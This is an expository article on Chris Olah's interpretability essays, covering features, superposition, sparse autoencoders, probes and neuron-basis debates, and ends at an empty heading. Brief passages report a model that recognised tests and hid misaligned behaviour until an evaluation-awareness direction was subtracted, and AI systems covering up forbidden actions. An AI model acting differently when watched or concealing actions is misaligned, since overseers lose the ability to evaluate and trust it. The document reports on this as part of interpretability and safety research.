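# Chris Olah's essays on features, variables and linear representations

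## The essays and the ideas they assume

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and, as Fortune (2026) reported in June, leads its interpretability research. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a neural network's internal numbers to work out what computation it carries out. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of this work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a relay of the site's feed, lists posts going back to December 2021, along with the older "Circuits" series that began in the online journal Distill in March 2020. The site carries both long research papers and short notes, and Olah wrote several of the notes between 2022 and 2024. In them he repeatedly asks what the units of a network's internal representation are, and what has to be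 true of those units for anyone to understand the network.

The earliest of these essays, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, came out on 27 June 2022 and compares a network's features to the variables of a computer program. *Distributed Representations*, published on 4 May 2023, distinguishes composition from superposition, two ideas that had shared a name. *Interpretability Dreams*, published on 24 May 2023, discusses what the field might one day build. The July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of small results and opinions dated 31 July, contains three more notes by Olah, one of which revises what "linear representation" ought to mean.

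These essays are informal, and Olah did not present them as research papers. He called the 2022 essay a very informal discussion of his intuitions. He closes both 2023 notes by asking readers to treat them as ideas that a colleague is sharing informally, and adds, "Mistakes are very possible!" In *Distributed Representations* he also disclaims any novelty, since neuroscientists might well have drawn the same distinction before him. The July 2024 issue opens by comparing its contents to a few minutes of talk at a lab meeting. The same wording still appeared above the update by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026.

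The essays contain arguments and toy examples, and hardly any data. They matter because Olah's team built an experimental programme on the same ideas, and he is a co-author of the two large papers that supply most of the evidence below. That programme is no longer the team's main work. Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that over the past year its priorities had shifted substantially towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

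### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. On a given input, each neuron outputs a single number. A layer's activation vector is the ordered list of these numbers. For a layer of 512 neurons, it has 512 entries and can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. Reading an activation vector along a direction means taking the dot product of the two, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Each neuron corresponds to the simplest sort of direction, with a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros everywhere else.

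The neurons supply one set of axes, or basis, for the space, but any space has infinitely many others. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), the paper that sets out the group's vocabulary most fully, Elhage, Hume and colleagues asked when the neuron axes deserve special attention. They don't in the case of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next layer multiplies by the inverse, the model computes exactly what it did before, although the coordinates have changed, so there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything. Many layers are different because they apply an activation function to each neuron separately. One such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so rotating the axes before a ReLU changes the output. Elhage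 and colleagues call the neuron axes in such a layer a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

"Feature" is hard to define, but it roughly means a unit of meaning that an activation vector can be broken down into, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout or the plural. In 2022 Olah was already unhappy with any definition limited to properties that people can name, since a network may well use properties that nobody has a word for. He leaned towards defining features as whatever "independent units" a representation decomposes into. He also suggested that a feature could be something a network would ideally devote a whole neuron to if it had enough neurons. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a version of this second definition in mind, but warned against settling on a definition too early.

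Whatever features are, there was some evidence that they correspond to directions. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" comes out near the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. Elhage and colleagues turned the intuition into a formula. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and on a given input it has a value xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector is then the sum of each value times its direction:

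x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

If "plural" had the direction (1, 0) and "female" the direction (0, 1), a word with the value 2 for "plural" and 1 for "female" would get the vector (2, 1). The formula describes only the step from features to activation vector. The network's earlier steps, such as detecting a snout from the pixels of a photograph, can be arbitrarily non-linear.

### More features than dimensions

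Neurons often carry more than one feature, so labelling each neuron is not enough to understand a layer. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Olah's group favoured an explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

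It is not obvious that this could work at all. The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions. When the three are equally important and equally rare, Elhage and colleagues observe, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, which means unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. Taking the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and applying a ReLU gives the following.

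| Features on (value 1) | Activation vector | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the threshold at zero removes the interference, so the layer recovers all three feature values exactly from two numbers. When two are on, it recovers the right features at half strength. When all three are on, their vectors cancel, and the output is the same as when none are on.

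Superposition reduces error only when features are sparse, meaning rarely on, because the triangle misreads features that are on together. Suppose each of the three features is on, with value 1, independently with probability p, and let the total error be the sum of the squared errors in the three readings. The triangle's error is 0 when one feature is on, 0.5 when two are on and 3 when all three are on, so its average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The obvious alternative is to give two features an axis each, drop the third and always guess its average value, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). The two averages are equal at p = 1/3. The triangle's error is about a twelfth of the alternative's if each feature is on 5% of the time, but more than twice as large if each is on half the time.

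Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. Their toy network squeezes made-up features into fewer dimensions, reads them back along the same directions, adds a constant to each reading and applies a ReLU. With two dimensions and five features of differing importance that were nearly always on, the trained network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, and five equally important features, each on 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network did not store extra features this way, because nothing removed the interference between them.

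They also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets, by dividing its squared length by the sum of the squares of all the features' projections onto its direction. In the triangle, that share is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered around two thirds for triangles, one half for pairs pointing in opposite directions, and three quarters for tetrahedra. This proves that superposition can arise in a trained network, but not that it is common in large ones, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would carry over.

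A polysemantic neuron also doesn't establish superposition by itself. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features occur equally often and never together, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated features, even though there is no superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from October 2026, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who took part in the early work on that network, now attributes the tangle to flaws in its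 architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. This criticism doesn't affect the geometry of the triangle, but researchers now dispute how much of it real networks use.

If superposition occurs, features don't match individual neurons, and researchers have to find the feature directions. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Its first half takes an activation vector and computes a value for every direction on the list, using a ReLU so that no value is negative. Its second half multiplies each direction by its value and adds the results to a constant vector. This is the *Toy Models* formula, except that the directions aren't known in advance. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the values, and the penalty on size pushes most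 values to zero. The autoencoder can recover thousands of values from a vector of a few hundred numbers only because nearly all the values are zero.

Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied most closely one that split the layer into 4,096 features. Most of these features seemed interpretable to them, but they stayed agnostic on whether a network is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Another worry is how many features remain to be found. By July 2024 the team had extracted 13 million from a version of Anthropic's model Claude, but Olah thought the full number was probably at least a hundred times larger. He noted that the 13 million included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but that Claude also had information about small coffee shops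 and street intersections there, presumably at least a hundred such things per neighbourhood.

### *Interpretability Dreams* and the trouble with probes

A linear probe takes much less work. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, collects a layer's activation vectors for photographs with and without dogs, and fits a linear function (one weight per neuron, plus a constant) that predicts the property. A good prediction does not by itself show that the layer has a dog feature.

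In *Interpretability Dreams* Olah explains why he distrusts that inference, and what he hopes to gain from the slower route of studying features and their connections first. Large models may have many millions of features, too many to study one at a time, so he hopes the features are themselves organised. In vision models they often form families that vary along some parameter, such as curve detectors for different orientations, and a few language-model neurons seem to follow a pattern like "word X in language Y". Above the families there might be larger structures, comparable to the organs of a body or the regions of a brain. Nearly all his examples come from vision models; he expects language models to have similar structure that superposition hides, which in 2023 was a guess. He starts with features because anyone testing a plausible hypothesis about a network will nearly always find something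 that correlates with it. For example, image classifiers reliably contain detectors for dog heads. But the layer just before has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a linear probe on that layer will combine them into a "dog detector" even if the network has not yet formed a dog feature there.

The warning rests on simple arithmetic. If one neuron outputs 1 for a snout and another outputs 1 for fur, a probe can add the two outputs and subtract 1.5. The result is positive only when both are present, which in practice means a dog. The researcher has done this addition, not the network. Olah had made the same point three weeks earlier with a layer that has a separate neuron for every pairing of a colour with a shape. A probe for "red" succeeds there by summing the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although in his view the layer has no feature for red.

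## The 2022 essay: features as the variables of a program

This distrust of probes rests on a view of what understanding a network would require. Olah set out that view in June 2022 by comparing a trained network to a compiled computer program. Someone who reverse engineers software starts from the binary, which contains machine instructions without the programmer's variable names or comments. In Olah's comparison, the network's parameters (the weights set by training) are the binary, the architecture is the processor that runs it, and the activations are the program's memory while it runs. A feature is a variable, whether it lies on one neuron or along some other direction. When a question about networks seemed slippery, Olah asked the same question about programs, and he thought many of the answers plausibly carried over.

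### Why code needs variables

Olah began with the problem of understanding any function that has a huge number of possible inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, or about 10³⁰. Checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years, and each extra pixel doubles the total. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. It is usually discussed as a problem for learning, since no learner can see an example of everything, but Olah pointed out that it is just as much a problem for interpretation.

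Olah argued that even the realistic part of the input space must have a great many dimensions, because any object could enter any photograph from any side. He had once been quite invested in the idea that only realistic inputs matter and that they fill a small part of the space. Researchers have two other ways to avoid the problem of many dimensions, but neither explains a realistic network as a whole. Some study toy networks with few inputs. Others examine a network's behaviour close to a single input, as saliency maps do when they mark the pixels that most affect the output.

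Programmers get past the curse of dimensionality because they have the code. A one-line program, such as "count the black pixels and answer yes if there are more than 50", determines the answer for all 10³⁰ images. A network's parameters are likewise a finite description of everything the network does. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are also large, and people often manage to understand those eventually. Olah concluded that interpretability would be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and that nobody should expect short explanations from it.

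But a description helps only readers who can understand it. A reader can't interpret the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. In a binary, the variable names are gone, and even the boundaries between variables can be unclear. Suppose two neighbouring bytes of memory hold 5 and 30. They might be two variables, such as a month and a day, or a single 16-bit number, 5 × 256 + 30 = 1,310. A reverse engineer has to divide the memory into variables correctly to understand the instructions that act on it.

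Likewise, a network parameter describes how strongly one activation affects a later one, so its meaning depends on what both activations represent. For example, two neurons might carry the features "plural" and "female", and a unit in the next layer should respond only to "plural". If each feature has its own neuron, the unit's weights are 1 and 0, and each weight makes sense alone. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron outputs 0.71 × plural − 0.71 × female and the other outputs 0.71 × plural + 0.71 × female. The unit then computes the same output as before if both its weights are 0.71. But someone who reads the weights one at a time will conclude from one that "female" lowers the unit's output and from the other that "female" raises it, when in fact the two effects cancel.

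Olah concluded that researchers must somehow break activations into pieces that they can understand independently. He allowed an exception for special cases such as attention-only transformers, language models that lack the layers of neurons found in ordinary ones. Much of what these models do is linear, and consecutive linear steps can be combined into one. For example, if a program doubles a number and then triples the result, a reader can describe it as multiplying by six, without mentioning the intermediate value. Similarly, researchers can describe an attention-only model's operations in terms of its inputs and outputs, which they generally understand already. In most networks, activation functions such as ReLU prevent steps from being combined this way.

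Olah thought that modularity, the division of a network into fairly separate parts, would help people understand the network but mattered less than features. Many others considered modularity the key. People can follow a program written as one giant function, even if it may be hard, but Olah found the idea of a program whose memory has no coherent variables "terrifying". Features also provide their own kind of modularity, because each parameter then connects just two features and a reader can consider it by itself.

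This argument is more conditional than the analogy suggests. A binary has variables to recover because a programmer put them in the source code, but nobody wrote source code for a network; training adjusted the parameters until the outputs were good. Olah asked readers to "assume for a moment" that networks operate on independent features. He gives a strong reason to think that reading the parameters requires a decomposition, but whether a suitable one exists is an empirical question.

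### What counts as a feature

Olah didn't mind that "feature" was hard to define, and cited Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which mathematicians keep revising a definition as counterexamples turn up. He thought a definition limited to properties that people can name was too narrow. Some researchers call any function of the input a feature, which is too broad. Under that definition, if "car" and "cat" are features, then so are "car plus cat" and "car minus cat". The two originals can be recovered from the two mixtures, so the mixtures carry the same information, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the originals. Olah still thought there was an important difference, because a car detector seems to correspond to something real behind the pixels, while a "car and cat detector" looks like an arbitrary mixture.

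His preferred definition, the independent units into which a representation decomposes, should capture that difference, though he admitted it was fuzzier. It works only if there is a fact about what the units are. If there is, and if sparse autoencoders find them, then autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer should find the same units, except that the larger ones may add units the smaller ones had no room for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They inserted directions from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these directions improved the smaller one's reconstructions, so it had been missing something, while others served much the same function as directions it already had. They also trained another autoencoder on the directions that an autoencoder had learned, and found that these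 were often sums of simpler ones. For example, a direction for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The method may cause some of this. Suppose the network stores Einstein as three features at right angles, each with the value 1. Listing the three separately gives values that total 3, while a single direction along their sum needs a value of only √3, about 1.73. Because the autoencoder is penalized for the total size of its values, training favors merging the three whenever there is a spare direction and Einstein comes up often enough. So the experiment is good evidence that sparse autoencoders don't find a unique list of smallest units, but it can't rule out that the network has one.

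Olah's other suggestion, that a feature is whatever a network would ideally devote a neuron to if it had enough neurons, has a similar problem because it doesn't specify how many is enough. A network with a thousand spare neurons might devote one to scientists, and a network with a billion might devote one to Einstein. Programs have this ambiguity too. A date can be one variable or three, and the better description depends on whether the code ever handles the month alone. Olah remarked that the meaning of a variable ultimately comes from how the program's operations use it. If so, one might expect features of several sizes, each suited to some of the network's operations, and no single correct list of them.

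### Bytes, neurons and the privileged basis

Reverse engineers benefit because most bytes in a program's memory represent a single thing. This is partly for the programmer's convenience and partly because processors have operations that act on whole bytes, which makes it efficient to keep related bits together. Olah thought activation functions often have a similar effect on neurons.

A small example shows why they might. If one neuron stands for "cat" and another for "car", a clear picture of a cat gives (1, 0), an ambiguous picture gives (0.5, 0.5), and a ReLU leaves both unchanged. If the neurons instead represent "cat plus car" and "car minus cat", the clear cat gives (1, −1) and the ambiguous picture gives (1, 0). The ReLU turns both into (1, 0), so later layers receive the same values for both pictures. This loss of information creates pressure against such mixtures during training,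 though other pressures, including superposition, can outweigh it. Olah conceded in the same essay that many neurons are hard to interpret simply, which he thought would make reverse engineering much harder but not impossible.

On the day the essay appeared, his group published a paper in which they tried to make features line up with neurons more often by replacing the usual activation function with SoLU, the softmax linear unit. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by a fraction between 0 and 1. The fractions add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of the total. With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) form a vector of the same length but shrink to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron keeps almost all its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four loses three quarters of it.

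Members of the team then judged 600 neurons from models of five sizes, without knowing which half came from models with SoLU. For each neuron, they typically read about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and noted whether they could quickly find a clear explanation. SoLU raised the share of neurons with such an explanation from 35% to 60%, but on its own it also made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. An extra normalisation step restored the performance. The team suspected that it did so partly by allowing superposition to return in weaker activations, where judges who read only the strongest passages would not notice it.

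### How well neurons serve as units

By October 2023 the group had turned to sparse autoencoders, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Several results from 2026 reopen the question of whether it is. They are easier to interpret if we separate what makes a neuron fire, which is all the SoLU judges had looked at, from how its firing affects the output.

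In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how neurons affect a model's output. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with about 459,000 neurons. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", and the score is the strength of that preference. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons by their estimated influence on the score, then tested the top-ranked neurons on 40 other pairs. They froze all the other neurons at their average outputs and measured how much of the preference remained. If the score is 4 for the intact model, 0 with every neuron frozen and 3.8 with only the chosen neurons free, the chosen neurons account for 95% of the behaviour. The researchers also froze the chosen neurons and left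 the rest free, to check that the preference disappeared.

About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in a sentence, came close to perfect on both tests, and a circuit of about 100 was enough to control the model's choice. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they measured a layer's output after a matrix had mixed the neurons' activations. When Arora and colleagues measured the activations before the mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. They suggest that the unmixed activations work better because their axes are a privileged basis. This result fits Olah's argument about bytes well, but it concerns one narrow grammatical skill, and a neuron can matter to verb agreement without having a meaning anyone could state.

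Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also tested descriptions of neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss, its error in predicting text, by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% as much of the damage as the best possible substitute of this kind would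 have.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text. Telling passages about Colorado from random passages takes less precision than telling them from passages about Utah. The 73% is better evidence, since the guesses had to track the neuron's strength token by token, though it leaves out weak activations. Tigges and colleagues also looked at how each neuron interacts with those before and after it, and found that most have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but note that whether a neuron qualifies can depend on what counts as a single concept, which is also the difficulty in defining a feature.

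The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) responded to the sparsity figure in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The ablation had spared one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. This matters because Olah's argument relied on the parameters being a description that people could eventually work through. No one could read an account of a single token involving 286,000 neurons without a great deal of automation, or some larger structure that groups them.

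*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what neurons add to the residual stream, the running total that a transformer keeps for each token and to which each layer adds its output. A neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, so whatever inputs make it fire, it can push the total only along that vector or in exactly the opposite direction. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of the Gospel writer John. It adds "John" in both cases, though it would look polysemantic if judged only by the topics of its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

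In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Olah's terms, unrelated lines of code may write to the same variable, and the variable can still hold one kind of thing. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it weakens the case for concluding from that finding that neurons are useless as units. Shone and Dunlap still usually had to change many neurons, not just one, to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

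### Is decomposition the central task?

Olah wrote in 2022 that finding and understanding interpretable neurons was "arguably" the central task of mechanistic interpretability, and that some decomposition into understandable parts seemed essential to the field's success. Two leading teams have since put their main effort elsewhere. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from complete reverse engineering to safety problems on which it could measure progress with today's models.

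One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had improved their scores for reconstruction and sparsity, without learning much about whether the autoencoders were useful. The reconstruction error remained significant and showed no sign of going away. The team had also predicted that probes built from autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods such as linear probes worked better.

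The team also drew on a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it was good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers needed only one useful direction, which they found by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%.

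Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's team a year later, gave reasons that focused more on urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Claude and other systems had also been involved in real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of these incidents often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

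Olah's argument was about what it takes to read a network's parameters, so none of this refutes it. The teams have decided that they can do much of what they need without reading the parameters. A monitor for deception is useful if it reliably detects deception, even if the network has no single feature for deception and the probe is adding up several others. The objection that *Interpretability Dreams* raises to probes matters more when investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, which is one of the questions they now ask.

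Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't want ambitious reverse engineering to stop either. They call it one bet among several, and would judge it by its results on practical tasks rather than by its approximation error. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on such tasks. The neurons they selected were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

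## The 2023 essay: two meanings of "distributed representation"

In May 2023 Olah wrote about how a network might spread its variables over neurons. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in a 1986 chapter also titled *Distributed Representations*, had called a representation local when each thing has its own computing element. "Distributed" came to describe nearly every other kind of representation. Spratling complained in *Local versus distributed* (2005) that the two terms describe neural codes poorly. Olah objected more specifically that "distributed" covered two strategies, composition and superposition, which have different properties and compete for the same neurons.

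### Four codes for a coloured shape

Olah's examples come from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 described four ways for neurons to represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making 16 possible objects, and each neuron is either on or off.

Thorpe's local code has one neuron for each of the 16 objects. His semi-local code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, 8 in all, so a red circle switches on the "red" and "circle" neurons. The highly distributed, or dense, code uses only 4 on-off neurons, whose 16 possible patterns are enough to give every object its own, but no single neuron means anything. In the semi-distributed code, groups of neurons stand for a colour or a shape. In Olah's version, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square.

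Pairs save no neurons with four colours, since three neurons form only three pairs. But ten neurons form 45 pairs, so 20 neurons, ten for colour and ten for shape, are enough for 45 colours and 45 shapes.

| Thorpe's code | Composition | Superposition | Neurons, 4 colours × 4 shapes | Neurons, 45 × 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | no | no | 16 | 2,025 |
| Semi-local | yes | no | 8 | 90 |
| Semi-distributed (pairs) | yes | yes | 8 | 20 |
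| Highly distributed | no | yes | 4 | 11 |

Thorpe's names put the codes on a single scale, but Olah classified them by two properties, shown in the middle columns of the table. On his account, the dense code's features are whole coloured shapes, as in the local code, rather than colour and shape separately. The dense code is therefore not a more extreme version of the semi-local one, even though it sometimes switches on four neurons where the semi-local code switches on two.

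### What a linear reader can select

In the simplest case, a neuron in the next layer adds up the weights of the neurons that are on and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. With the local code, this linear rule can select any set of objects. To select black circles and white triangles, for example, the neurons for those two objects get a weight of 1 and the other fourteen get a weight of 0.

A linear reader of the compositional code can select any colour, any shape or any single object. But it can't accept black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. Call the weights for black, white, circle and triangle b, w, c and t. The accepted objects have the totals b + c and w + t, and the rejected ones have b + t and w + c. Each pair of totals adds up to b + w + c + t. If both accepted totals were above the threshold and neither rejected total was, this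 sum would be both more than twice the threshold and at most twice the threshold, which is impossible. To make this selection, the network needs an extra neuron for at least one of the two accepted combinations.

The dense code also fails at simpler tasks, such as detecting red. Suppose the four red objects have the patterns 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111, where each digit shows whether one neuron is on. A reader for "red" must accept 0011 and 1100 but reject 0110 and 1001. Each of these pairs switches on every neuron exactly once, so their totals again have the same sum, and no linear reader can accept both patterns in one pair while rejecting both in the other. A linear reader would exist if the red objects were instead the four with the first two neurons on, because it could check just those two neurons. But only 88 of the 1,820 ways to choose four patterns for red, about 5%, allow a linear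 reader.

The dense code also can't represent intermediate values. If neurons can be partly on, a compositional code can represent purple by half-activating "red" and "blue". In the dense code, the point halfway between 0011 and 1100 is also halfway between 0110 and 1001, so it doesn't show which pair is being mixed.

Composition also helps with learning. Suppose a network has learned to respond to red circles, squares and triangles, and is then shown a red star for the first time. With the compositional code, the response carries over because the same "red" neuron is on, whereas with the local code the red star has its own neuron, whose weight is untrained. People sometimes credited distributed representations with both this generalisation and room for more features than neurons. Olah argued that the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition, and that a network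 gets more of one by giving up some of the other.

### How many features fit

Counting patterns shows the trade-off. Twenty on-off neurons have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, patterns. Representing every combination of n features takes 2ⁿ patterns, so these neurons have room for only 20 features. If exactly three features are on at a time, the network needs only one pattern for each possible trio, and the limit rises to 185. The limit is 1,448 with exactly two on and 1,048,576 with exactly one. Combinations that never occur leave what Olah called "holes" in the space, where a network can put other features.

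These limits guarantee only that there are enough patterns, and reading the features out linearly requires more. A linear readout for one of the 1,448 features has to respond to all 1,447 pairs that include it. If the patterns for those pairs are unrelated, this is the red objects problem on a much larger scale.

A network can instead give every feature a fixed direction and add the directions up, which makes features easier to read but causes interference. Suppose 1,448 features have random directions in a space of 20 neurons with continuous outputs, and only one feature is on. That feature has a reading of 1, but about 15 of the others also have readings above 0.5. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01, so false readings above 0.5 almost never occur.

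Olah connected this to compressed sensing, which studies when a few measurements are enough to recover a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. If k of n numbers are non-zero, recovery takes on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. With neurons as the measurements, n can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons for a fixed k. However, the standard recovery methods solve an optimisation problem for each input, while a network's next layer has only a matrix multiplication and an activation function.

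### Which colour goes with which shape

The compositional code can be ambiguous when a scene contains two objects. A red circle beside a blue square activates "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so does a red square beside a blue circle. This is a form of the binding problem. The local code avoids it, and Olah listed the ability to represent any set of objects as one of that code's advantages.

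In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had already argued that neural networks are intrinsically limited in how they can express such relations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the remedies proposed over the decades. It uses the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the network just adds a duck vector to a capybara vector, the result is the same when the capybara is on top.

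One remedy is to multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them, which gives Ax + By. Matrix A can copy the upper animal into the first two of four entries, and B can copy the lower animal into the last two. If the duck is (1, 0) and the capybara is (0, 1), the duck on the capybara becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and the capybara on the duck becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). In a space with many dimensions, A and B can instead be random rotations, so that the two positions share entries but are still nearly at right angles. Wattenberg and Viégas noted that the network would then be using superposition to create a kind of composition, although Olah had found the two to be in tension.

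A transformer could do something similar, since an attention layer multiplies information from one token by a matrix and adds the result to another token's vector. It could also keep objects apart by storing them at different tokens. If it uses matrices, a sparse autoencoder may list "duck on top" and "duck underneath" as two unrelated directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features and warn that they could mislead anyone trying to control a model. For example, the direction that best detects toxic text might record that the previous word was toxic, while the model's next word depends more on the current one. They called this analysis speculative, and in 2024 it was an open question whether real networks fit the idealised case. The risk for Olah's programme is that a complete list of features would still not show which animal is on top.

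### Dark matter

Wattenberg and Viégas used the phrase "dark matter" for information of this kind that a search for features would miss. In a note in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah used it for features too rare to find. He estimated that the 13 million features extracted from Claude were perhaps a hundredth of the total, which would put the total above a billion. His examples included San Francisco's coffee shops and street corners, as well as himself, since Claude had learned who he was but the team was a long way from extracting a "Chris Olah" feature. He compared sparse autoencoders to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. The rarest features might never be extracted unless the method became far more efficient.

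Olah's distinction between composition and superposition gives a reason to doubt the inference from the number of things Claude knows about to the number of features it has. A network might represent a coffee shop as a combination of more general features, and forty independent yes-or-no properties are enough to tell a trillion places apart. But a linear reader can't select arbitrary sets from a compositional code. To pick out the coffee shops that close on Mondays, a network would probably need units for many particular combinations. The number of missing features therefore depends on how regular Claude's knowledge is, which we can't determine from the San Francisco example.

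In *The Next Five Hurdles*, another note in the same issue, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem. He thought researchers had since made very significant progress on it and could turn to the next problems. One of these was interference weights, connections that exist only because features overlap. In the example with 20 neurons, a unit that reads one feature would also have a sizeable connection to about 15 unrelated features.

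Anthropic's researchers were still working on this problem in August 2026. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect list of features would not remove it, because the features still have to pass through a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. Large weights can then connect features that never occur together, and someone reading the weights could mistake such a connection for part of the mechanism.

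### Cammarata's case against superposition

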